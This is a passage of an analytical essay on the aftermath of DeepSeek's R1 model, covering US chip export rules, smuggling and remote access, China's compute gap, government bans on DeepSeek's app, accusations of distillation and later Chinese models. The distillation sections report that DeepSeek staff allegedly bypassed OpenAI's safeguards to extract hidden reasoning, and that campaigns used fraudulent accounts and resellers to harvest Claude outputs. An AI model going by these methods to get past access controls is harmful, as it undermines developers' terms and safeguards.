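A developer needs far more compute if many people use its model. R1 performs about 74 billion operations for each token it writes, or about two per active parameter. An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning therefore takes about 7 × 10¹⁴ operations. V3's training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, as much as 4.5 billion such answers. If ten million people each asked ten such questions a day, in about six weeks they would use as much compute as the training run.

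For nearly three weeks in February 2025, DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from developers who used its models, blaming a shortage of server capacity. Sudden popularity would have strained any company, and OpenAI rationed a new image generator the next month, but export controls kept DeepSeek from simply ordering H100s. Releasing R1's weights partly got around the shortage, because Microsoft and other companies with plenty of chips were soon running the model for their own customers. This gave DeepSeek influence but little revenue.

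The H20 was unusually important for running models such as R1. When a model answers a user, the chips must repeatedly fetch its parameters from memory, so memory often limits the speed. The H20 has only about 15 per cent of the H100's processing speed, but its memory is larger and faster. A standard server with eight H20s has 768 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold R1's 671 billion parameters at one byte each, while one with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, which is too little. The 2023 rule was based on processing performance and did not cover memory, so the H20 remained legal to export.

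RAND's February commentary recommended limiting the H20 because chips matter for running models as well as training them. Reasoning models strengthened this case because they write thousands of tokens before they answer. RAND's reason was better than the one Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had given in their letter.

### How the rules changed

The US government changed its chip export rules several times in the two years after R1. Officials and politicians often mentioned DeepSeek when they discussed China, but most of the documented reasons for the changes were not about DeepSeek.

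| Date | Change | Part played by R1 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule | None, since R1 was not out |
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a licence | Supporters invoked it; the official reason did not |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department drops the Diffusion Rule | No documented part |
| July 2025 | The government promises licences for the H20 | No documented part |
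| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the H200 | No documented part |
| November 2026 | A new rule covers rented chips abroad | No documented part |

Most of the Diffusion Rule never applied. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the rule. The department said the rule would stifle innovation and that putting dozens of countries in a second tier had insulted them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, mentions protests from industry and American allies.

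R1 did bear on the part of the rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is about thirty times as many as V3 took to train, so the control would not have covered a model as good as R1 even if an American company had built it.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. Of the changes to export controls, this is the one most likely to have been influenced by R1. Two members of Congress had asked for it in January, and Trump's officials had reportedly discussed it that same week. But Biden's officials had also considered it, and Nvidia told investors that the government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. R1 probably added to the pressure, but it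 is not the documented cause.

The restriction lasted three months. In July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the sales were needed to restart Chinese shipments of essential industrial materials. In August, Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the chip in China. By July, the H20 had become something to bargain with in the trade dispute, though it was still as useful in a supercomputer as it had been in April.

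In December 2025, after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 chip, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance. The government formally eased its licensing policy in January 2026 and began reviewing applications one by one. The new policy covered chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, compared with the limit of 4,800 set in 2023. It capped sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States, and the chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff.

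Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says the decision followed months of lobbying by Huang. Senators have also asked about a $25 million donation towards Trump's White House ballroom, made a couple of months before the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). The timing alone does not show that the donation influenced the decision.

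The Council on Foreign Relations paper *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Actual sales were far smaller, with Nvidia selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. At around $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, and at that pace selling three million would take more than nine years. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips but did not explain why.

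Before the latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026, Chinese companies could often rent chips in Malaysia or Singapore that they could not import. Sellers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing to companies headquartered in China.

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. The cluster DeepSeek used to train V3 would have been 2.7 times the limit.

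The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. It also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the controls through remote access, and its announcement does not mention DeepSeek. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to a scandal about Huang. The rule did follow the scandal, but the scandal does not fully explain its origin, since The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* shows that the industry had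 been expecting it for some time.

In early December 2026, Nvidia could apparently still apply to sell H200s to China but was not shipping any, and China still could not legally buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Two bipartisan bills were pending in Congress. The Chip Security Act would require ways to check where exported chips are, and the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review sales.

### Smuggling and Huang's testimony

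American investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had long denied this. Huang explained that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell finished machines to data centres and cloud companies. He said the diversion happened further along, with "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said Nvidia had complied with the export rules and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. But Megaspeed had kept Nvidia's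 staff from inspecting some boxed servers, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025.

Huang did not say how many chips had reached China or who had them, so his testimony adds nothing to what we know about R1. It does weaken Nvidia's case, because the company had assured officials for years that its best chips were not being diverted. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Smuggling on that scale shows that enforcement was poor. It also suggests that the controls were making chips scarce in China, since few buyers would pay smugglers for something they could easily order.

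Renting chips was probably a larger gap in the controls than smuggling them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report relaying the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign chips at the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026, with 2.8 million expected by the end of 2027. The forecast predates the November rule. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post relaying The Information, reports that Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China and used those chips to train its Kimi K3 model. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, complained about the same practice in his opening statement (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

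The new rule will be hard to enforce because officials need to know who the final customer is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argued that the government could not know how China was using rented chips unless it made suppliers identify their customers.

### The gap in computing power in late 2026

Cottier and Bye (2026), researchers at Epoch AI, compared Chinese and American data centres in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the three largest in China. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much heat the buildings could shed, and from that how much power the computers could use. Using estimates of Huawei's sales, they then concluded that the site probably holds about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each with about three-quarters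 of the computing power of an H100, and 8,000 older chips.

That makes the site equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The estimate is rough, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000, so Colossus 2 could be 8 to about 31 times as large. The same research group estimates that all the 910B and 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026 are equivalent to roughly 900,000 H100s, somewhat less than Colossus 2 alone. If the estimate for rented chips is right, Chinese companies had access to about as much computing power abroad as all those Huawei chips could provide.

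Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which the Biden administration restricted in December 2024, a few weeks before R1. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which implies about 99 times the output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

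These figures count heavily against the idea that the controls had so far backfired by creating a strong Chinese chip industry. Huawei would have trailed Nvidia even without controls, but Chinese companies could then have bought Nvidia's chips. Chinese executives were also talking about the shortage, and eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January that they were lowering expectations of overtaking the United States.

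The gap in models stayed small, which is harder to explain. Under the formula for delay, a developer with 14 times less compute should be nearly two years behind if costs fall fourfold a year. NIST measured a lag of about eight months. The difference is partly because no developer uses a whole data centre for one training run, and because Chinese companies learn from American ones. Rented and smuggled chips probably account for much of the rest. If they do, and the government enforces the November rule, the lag should be clearly longer than eight months by the end of 2027. If it is not, it will be hard to defend the claim that the controls only needed more time.

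## Bans, investigations and accusations of copying

The chip controls limited which chips DeepSeek could buy. From late January 2025, governments also began to restrict the use of its products, and American companies and officials accused it of copying American models. If DeepSeek had learned a great deal from those models, R1 was weaker evidence of what China could do on its own.

### Restrictions on using DeepSeek

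People can use R1 through DeepSeek's app or online service, or by downloading the weights. The app and online service send whatever a user types to DeepSeek's servers in China, but a downloaded copy can run on other computers without sending DeepSeek anything. Nearly all the restrictions applied to the app and online service, not to the weights.

| Date in 2025 | Authority | What it restricted | Main ground |
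|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January | US Navy | Any use by its members | Security and ethics |
| 30 January | Italy's data-protection regulator | Processing of Italian users' data | Privacy |
| 31 January | Texas | Use on state government devices | Security |
| 3 February | Taiwan | Use in the public sector | Security |
| 4 February | Australia | Use on federal government devices | Security |
| 15 February | South Korea's privacy regulator | New downloads of the app | Privacy |
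| 9 July | Czech Republic | Use in public administration | Security |

Italy's regulator first asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, but EU privacy law covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. The regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data and opened an investigation. Mercer and colleagues describe this as a country-wide ban. The app did disappear from Italian app stores, but the order did not cover copies of R1 running on other people's computers.

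Several South Korean ministries, including defence and trade, blocked DeepSeek on their computers in early February. DeepSeek then agreed with the country's privacy regulator to suspend new downloads, though people who already had the app could keep using it. In April the regulator reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent, including the text of their questions, which went to a company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek revised its privacy terms, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

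The bans on government devices had no end date. Australia told its agencies to remove all DeepSeek products, apps and web services. The Czech cybersecurity agency's warning covered the app and the online service but exempted open models that ran locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers. This narrower scope fits the risk better than a ban on everything from DeepSeek.

In the United States, NASA and the Commerce Department also blocked DeepSeek for their staff, and New York and Virginia followed Texas in February. Like employers, these authorities needed no proof of spying to keep an app off their own computers, and they had reasonable grounds for caution. DeepSeek said in its privacy policy that it stored data in China, where a 2017 law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. In late January, researchers at the security company Wiz also found a DeepSeek database open to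 anyone on the internet, with more than a million lines of logs that included users' chats.

Congress considered going further. On 29 January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban the import of Chinese AI technology. Lawyers thought it might make downloading R1 a crime. In February members of both parties introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, and in June Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi proposed keeping AI from China and other adversaries out of all federal agencies. None of these bills passed that year, and Congress did not take up Hawley's, the only one that would have stopped ordinary Americans from using R1's weights. The annual defence law of December 2025 did order the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or High-Flyer from its systems, with exceptions for purposes such as testing.

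### The House committee's report

On 16 April 2025 the House committee led by Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi published the results of its own investigation, calling DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security". The evidence for its four main findings varied widely in quality.

The committee's first claim was that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China, and it could cite the company's own privacy policy. It added that the security company Feroot had found code connecting DeepSeek's web login page to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company barred from the American market. The committee admitted that nobody had confirmed how much data passed through this connection.

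The second finding was that the chatbot alters or suppresses answers on politically sensitive topics 85 per cent of the time. Testers chose the prompts for their sensitivity, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, but the censorship is real and Chinese law requires it. It is less clear how much of it remains in the downloaded model. Mercer and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that the censorship seemed to be absent when R1 ran locally. CAISI later ran DeepSeek's models on its own servers and found that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did.

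The committee also reported an estimate that DeepSeek had about 60,000 Nvidia chips, some 50,000 of which it could have bought legally at the time. It concluded that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation to build R1. It based this finding on information from American companies, above all OpenAI, which told the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract reasoning from its models. OpenAI also said that the employees had used its models to grade answers and filter training data, and that R1's phrasing and patterns of reasoning resembled those of its own models.

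In February, the Chinese foreign ministry had already responded to the charge of spying, saying that the government never asks companies to collect or store data illegally. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, called the copying charge ironic because OpenAI and other American developers face lawsuits for training on other people's work without permission.

The committee also treated R1 as a warning that Chinese AI progress could take the United States by surprise. It quoted an unnamed American AI executive as saying that the supposed 18-month American lead was "closer to three months". It recommended that agencies monitor China's progress towards AGI, including the most important researchers, data centres and energy projects, and that the armed forces include advanced AI in their planning exercises. Despite its alarm, the committee mostly asked for better intelligence, tighter export controls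 and a ban on government purchases.

### Alleged links to the Chinese military

The report by the House Select Committee on the CCP connected DeepSeek to the Chinese military mainly by association, noting, for example, that Liang had studied under an academic whose research included drone swarms. In its weekly newsletter, *The Select* (2025), the committee claimed more directly that DeepSeek had links to the military and that military research institutes had used the company's tools to write code and develop models.

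In June 2025 the unnamed American official who told Reuters about DeepSeek's H100s also said that the company had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The official said that DeepSeek's name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese armed forces and related organisations, and that the company had provided services to military research institutes.

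R1's licence lets anyone use it, so military engineers could have downloaded it without DeepSeek's help or knowledge. Procurement records that mention DeepSeek may describe purchases of computers set up to run its models. Providing services directly to a military institute would be much stronger evidence of cooperation, but the official gave no public proof that DeepSeek had done so. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security, argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political freedom to refuse when the Communist Party asks for help. Even without proof that DeepSeek has cooperated, that is a good reason for armies and ministries to avoid its online service, but it applies equally to every Chinese developer.

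The US government could have put DeepSeek on two lists. One is the Pentagon's list of companies it believes support the Chinese military. That list grew to 188 companies in June 2026, and the best-known additions included Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to Stan (2026), in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*. The other is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which requires a licence to export American technology to the companies on it. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

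Remler wrote that same month that the United States had not sanctioned any Chinese AI developer since 2024, but the Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List five days before R1 came out and added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025. Remler does seem to be right about DeepSeek. Nearly a year and a half after R1, the administration evidently valued its relations with China more than whatever a listing would achieve. A listing would not have kept Americans from using R1, because the Entity List restricts sales to a company, not the use of its products.

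### How distillation works

Google researchers developed the modern form of distillation in 2015 as a way to make small models almost as good as large ones. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. In the original method, the developer trains the small model, the student, to reproduce all the probabilities of the large one, the teacher, by minimising:

loss = −Σ p(teacher) × log p(student), summed over all possible next tokens

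This requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which a rival usually lacks. A paying customer of OpenAI or Anthropic mostly sees just the finished text. The developer can still train the student to make that text more likely:

loss = −log p(student) for each token that the teacher wrote

The second loss is equivalent to the first when averaged over enough of the teacher's answers, but the student learns less from each answer. In practice, a developer writes many questions, collects the teacher's answers, discards the bad ones and trains the student on the rest. The developer can also have the teacher write new questions or grade the student's attempts.

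DeepSeek's own experiments show how well training on another model's outputs can work. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning alone, and the model scored 47.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME problems. The same base model scored 72.6 per cent when DeepSeek trained it on R1's outputs instead. The model trained on R1's outputs still fell short of R1, and it started from a capable base model that Alibaba had trained.

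Toner (2026) explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that distillation can replace or shorten some stages of training, mainly by supplying data, but cannot be used to steal a whole model, which would require the file of weights. Distillation is also common and legitimate. Google distils its large Gemini models into cheaper ones, and academics routinely distil commercial models for research. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing products, so a company that does this without permission breaks a contract but does not necessarily commit a crime.

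### Why it is hard to prove

Showing that R1 owed its ability to OpenAI would require proving that DeepSeek controlled the suspicious accounts, that the answers they obtained from OpenAI's models went into R1's training data, and that R1 would have been clearly worse without those answers. OpenAI's records can help identify who controlled the accounts. Only DeepSeek knows what it trained R1 on, and it has not published the data. Measuring the effect of the answers would mean retraining R1 without them.

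Resemblance between DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models is weak evidence of copying. V3 sometimes generated replies that identified it as ChatGPT, but it could have learned this from ordinary web pages. By 2024 the web contained a great deal of text written by ChatGPT, and any company that collected web pages for training would have picked some of it up.

When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek said that V3's base model had learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but that the company had not deliberately added such material. It also told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure of this, but that other groups' replications suggested DeepSeek's method worked well enough without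 such copying.

OpenAI had also hidden o1's full reasoning from users and showed them only a summary. A rival could easily collect o1's answers but would have needed a workaround to get the reasoning, which was the most valuable part. OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek got around its safeguards therefore matters more than the evidence of similar phrasing, but OpenAI has not published the records behind that claim.

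### The accusations from 2025 to 2026

In its first public statement, on 29 January 2025, OpenAI said only that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models", as Mercer and colleagues record. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was already claiming "substantial evidence" of distillation. OpenAI was more definite in a memo to the House committee in February 2026. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes its claim that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically, and that accounts associated with them had used third-party routers to hide the source of their requests.

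Eleven days later Anthropic published the most detailed report by any company, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which describes campaigns by three Chinese companies involving over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, account information and the timing of requests, sometimes with help from other firms. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

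DeepSeek's share was about 150,000 exchanges, or 1 per cent. Anthropic says it traced them to particular researchers at the company, who had asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, grade answers against a set of criteria, and answer sensitive questions in ways Chinese censors would accept. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train the small models it distilled from R1, so 150,000 exchanges is a useful but not huge amount of data. But a small number of good examples can matter, since R1's own training began with only a few thousand.

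Anthropic competes with all three companies and has long campaigned for chip controls. It used its findings to argue that Chinese progress depended partly on American models and so did not show that the controls had failed. Anthropic's interests are a reason to be careful with its conclusions, but less of a reason to doubt the traffic it recorded.

In April 2026, a White House memo accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026) notes that the allegation seemed to be based on American AI companies' suspicions. A week earlier, Mahmood (2026) had testified to the House committee for the America First Policy Institute, supporting the distillation charge against R1 by citing the committee's own 2025 report, which relied heavily on OpenAI.

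In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models by extracting billions of tokens from them, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said that DeepSeek had used it since at least late 2024 to train V3 and R1.

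The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled for V3 and R1. At least eight of them, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, so DeepSeek could not have used them for that model. The list also leaves out o1, the model that R1 matched and that OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of copying. The agencies may have meant the later versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025. In that case, the list may be good evidence about those updates, but it adds almost nothing about the original R1, the model that caused the surprise.

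The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data. Buying the data would add little to the total, since a billion tokens of o1's output cost $60,000 at OpenAI's list price. The agencies' point is stronger if the true cost includes what American companies spent building the models that produced the data, which a company that distils those models does not have to pay.

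### China's replies

Chinese officials denied theft and defended distillation. China's embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that, after the September advisory, a foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to its own technological strength.

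The commerce ministry gave a fuller answer in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and accused the United States of double standards. It also promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The comparison with American companies is only partly fair, because Chinese developers publish their weights and generally permit distillation, while Anthropic describes fake accounts and resellers that got around a ban on Chinese customers.

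In private, the Chinese position was a little softer. American and Chinese officials had discussed the matter in Chengdu in July 2026, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The Chinese side said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments.

### How much copying would reduce the surprise

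People who know the industry disagree about how much of China's AI progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Toner thought it was unlikely to be the primary factor, and warned against policies that assume Chinese progress rests only on theft.

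The way R1 was built supports Toner's view. DeepSeek could have used American models' answers as examples of reasoning, general training data and grades, but a chatbot's replies do not reveal the kind of engineering behind V3, such as its architecture, its 8-bit training or the software that kept 2,048 slowed-down chips busy. The reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero used simple programs to score mathematics and code, and did not need another model's answers.

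The timing is harder to interpret. DeepSeek previewed R1 in November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI previewed o1. Ten weeks is very little time to develop the method from nothing, so DeepSeek was probably already working on it when o1 appeared, but it is long enough for distillation. Also in November, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described collecting about 5,000 of o1's answers and using them to train an Alibaba model, according to AsiaOne.

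Even if DeepSeek did copy, the belief in a two-year lead is hard to defend. R1 came out four months after the o1 preview, so using American outputs would have had to save DeepSeek about 20 months for it to have been two years behind without them. Training R1-Zero with this kind of reinforcement learning took about eight days of computing, and other groups soon got the method to work. A saving of several months is plausible, which would put DeepSeek perhaps six months to a year behind on its own. A gap that small would still have surprised most people in January 2025.

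Distillation matters more for predicting what would happen next. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in September 2026 that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us". He would be right about a company that only distilled. But his confidence seems excessive, because a company that also does good research of its own can use distillation to catch up and then overtake the company whose models it distilled.

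American developers could also make copying harder. The agencies advised them to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, though Toner warned that stricter measures would also affect legitimate customers. The surest defence is not to sell access to a model at all. A developer that kept its best system for its own use would lose revenue, but rivals would have no answers to train on and might take much longer to catch up than DeepSeek did with o1.

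## China's response and the Chinese releases that followed

On 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out, Liang Wenfeng attended a meeting in Beijing where China's premier, Li Qiang, asked scholars, entrepreneurs and others to comment on the government's annual work report. Li's office must have chosen the guests before R1 was famous, so somebody near the top of the Chinese government had noticed DeepSeek earlier than most people in Washington. On 17 February, Liang and other business leaders met President Xi Jinping. Xi's main aim was to reassure private companies after several difficult years, not to discuss AI.

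### What Beijing did with R1

Chinese officials and state media presented R1 as a sign that American pressure was failing. Graphika, an American company that studies online influence campaigns, found that the accounts of Chinese diplomats, embassies and state media were promoting DeepSeek as a challenge to American dominance days before Nvidia's shares fell. In March the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told reporters that "where there is blockade, there is breakthrough". Wang had a reason to argue that chip controls backfire whether or not they did, because Americans who believed him might drop the controls.

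Government bodies quickly adopted the models. By late February, Reuters had counted at least 13 city governments and 10 state-owned energy companies that said they were using DeepSeek. One district of Shenzhen announced 70 "digital employees" that ran on DeepSeek's models and helped with paperwork. From March, military hospitals, the paramilitary People's Armed Police and offices that plan for wartime mobilisation used DeepSeek for non-combat work. The announcements probably overstate how much the models were used, because local officials wanted to show enthusiasm for a company that the premier and the president had honoured.

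The government also began to protect what DeepSeek's staff knew. The Information reported in March that some employees had handed in their passports and could no longer travel abroad freely. DeepSeek had already published R1's weights and much of its method, so its engineers' knowledge was most of what the government could still protect.

### What Chinese officials feared

The Wall Street Journal reported at about the same time that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and executives to avoid visiting the United States. They worried that a traveller might reveal confidential information, or that American authorities might detain one as a bargaining chip. The fear of detention had some basis, since Canada had arrested a senior Huawei executive at American request in 2018.

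Chinese officials and scholars who discussed the American reaction mostly expected economic pressure. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, complained at the Paris summit in February 2025 that bad relations between the two countries were making it harder to manage the risks of AI. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) is a later example of this view among scholars, and cites a White House memo, bills in Congress and an arrangement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to resist distillation as examples of American escalation.

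No prominent Chinese official seems to have warned publicly that R1 might provoke an attack. If officials feared one privately, outsiders would have trouble detecting it. But the Chinese government publicised R1 and let companies keep releasing strong models for anyone to examine. If it had expected an attack on its AI industry, it would have had good reason to hide the industry's progress.

### DeepSeek V4 and Huawei's chips

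After R1's release, Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, but the switch went badly at first. *Chinese AI model delays end casual open weight era* relays a Financial Times report that DeepSeek postponed its next model because it could not train it on Huawei chips. Huawei had sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's chips for running the model. Training demands more of new hardware than running a model does, because a fault in a few chips can interrupt a run that lasts for weeks. The government's policy may therefore have delayed the model by several months.

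DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, fifteen months after R1. The larger version had 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as R1, and could take in a million tokens at once. Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, supported it on their chips. In September, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. According to Huawei's published specifications, each chip has about half the processing speed of an H100, so the site would equal roughly 80,000 H100s, or about forty times the cluster that trained V3. DeepSeek probably would not plan this if it still thought Huawei's chips were unusable. However, it may intend to use them mainly for answering users, and the plan does not prove that it can train a leading model on them.

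The Executive Brief's *Anthropic told to cut off non-U.S. access* puts V4 at about the level of two American models from February and March 2026, and reports that DeepSeek estimated its own lag at three to six months. NIST estimated eight months. A developer is unlikely to exaggerate how far behind it is, so the true lag is probably at least three months.

V4 showed that R1 had not been a fluke, but it seems to have caused much less alarm. Bluesky posts did not surge as much as they had around R1, and Taboga chose a later release from another Chinese company to compare with R1. By April 2026 most people who followed AI expected DeepSeek to produce good, cheap models, so they learned little from another one. Users were more interested than investors, and by early June DeepSeek handled nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter.

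### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. It came third on a broad index of abilities from the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It beat both in blind tests of building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

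K3 was a smaller surprise than R1. Fortune (2026) reported that many observers, including Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model this close to the best American ones for at least another six months. By comparison, people who believed in January 2025 that the United States had a two-year lead were wrong by about 20 months.

K3's price advantage was also much smaller than R1's. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol and less than a third of Fable 5's. But K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model on the same tests, so Taboga prefers to compare the cost of running the whole Artificial Analysis index, which was $2,437 for K3, $3,443 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 for Fable 5. By that measure K3 was 29 per cent cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol and 57 per cent cheaper than Fable 5, whereas R1's output price had been 96 per cent below o1's. K3 was also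 the slowest of the six models he compared. Two of the others, Grok 4.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, were somewhat weaker but cost less than a third as much to test.

The table gives his figures for the two releases. The changes are measured between the closes on 24 and 27 January 2025 for R1, and between the closes on 15 and 17 July 2026 for K3.

| | R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
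| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| World technology shares | −4.2% | −4.4% |
| World semiconductor shares | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | Not listed | −35.1% |

Taboga argues that investors took R1 as news about how much computing AI needs, which hurt the companies that supply it. K3 came with no claim of unusually cheap training, but it showed that one more company could sell a model close to the best at roughly the going price, which hurt companies selling similar models. Zhipu had made the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 replaced it. Shares of Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop AI models, barely moved. Both have large businesses in other fields and many ways to make money from AI.

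After R1, Nvidia's shares fell about four times as much as technology shares in general. After K3, they fell about as much as technology shares and less than other chip companies' shares, so there is little sign that investors expected K3 to reduce demand for Nvidia's products.

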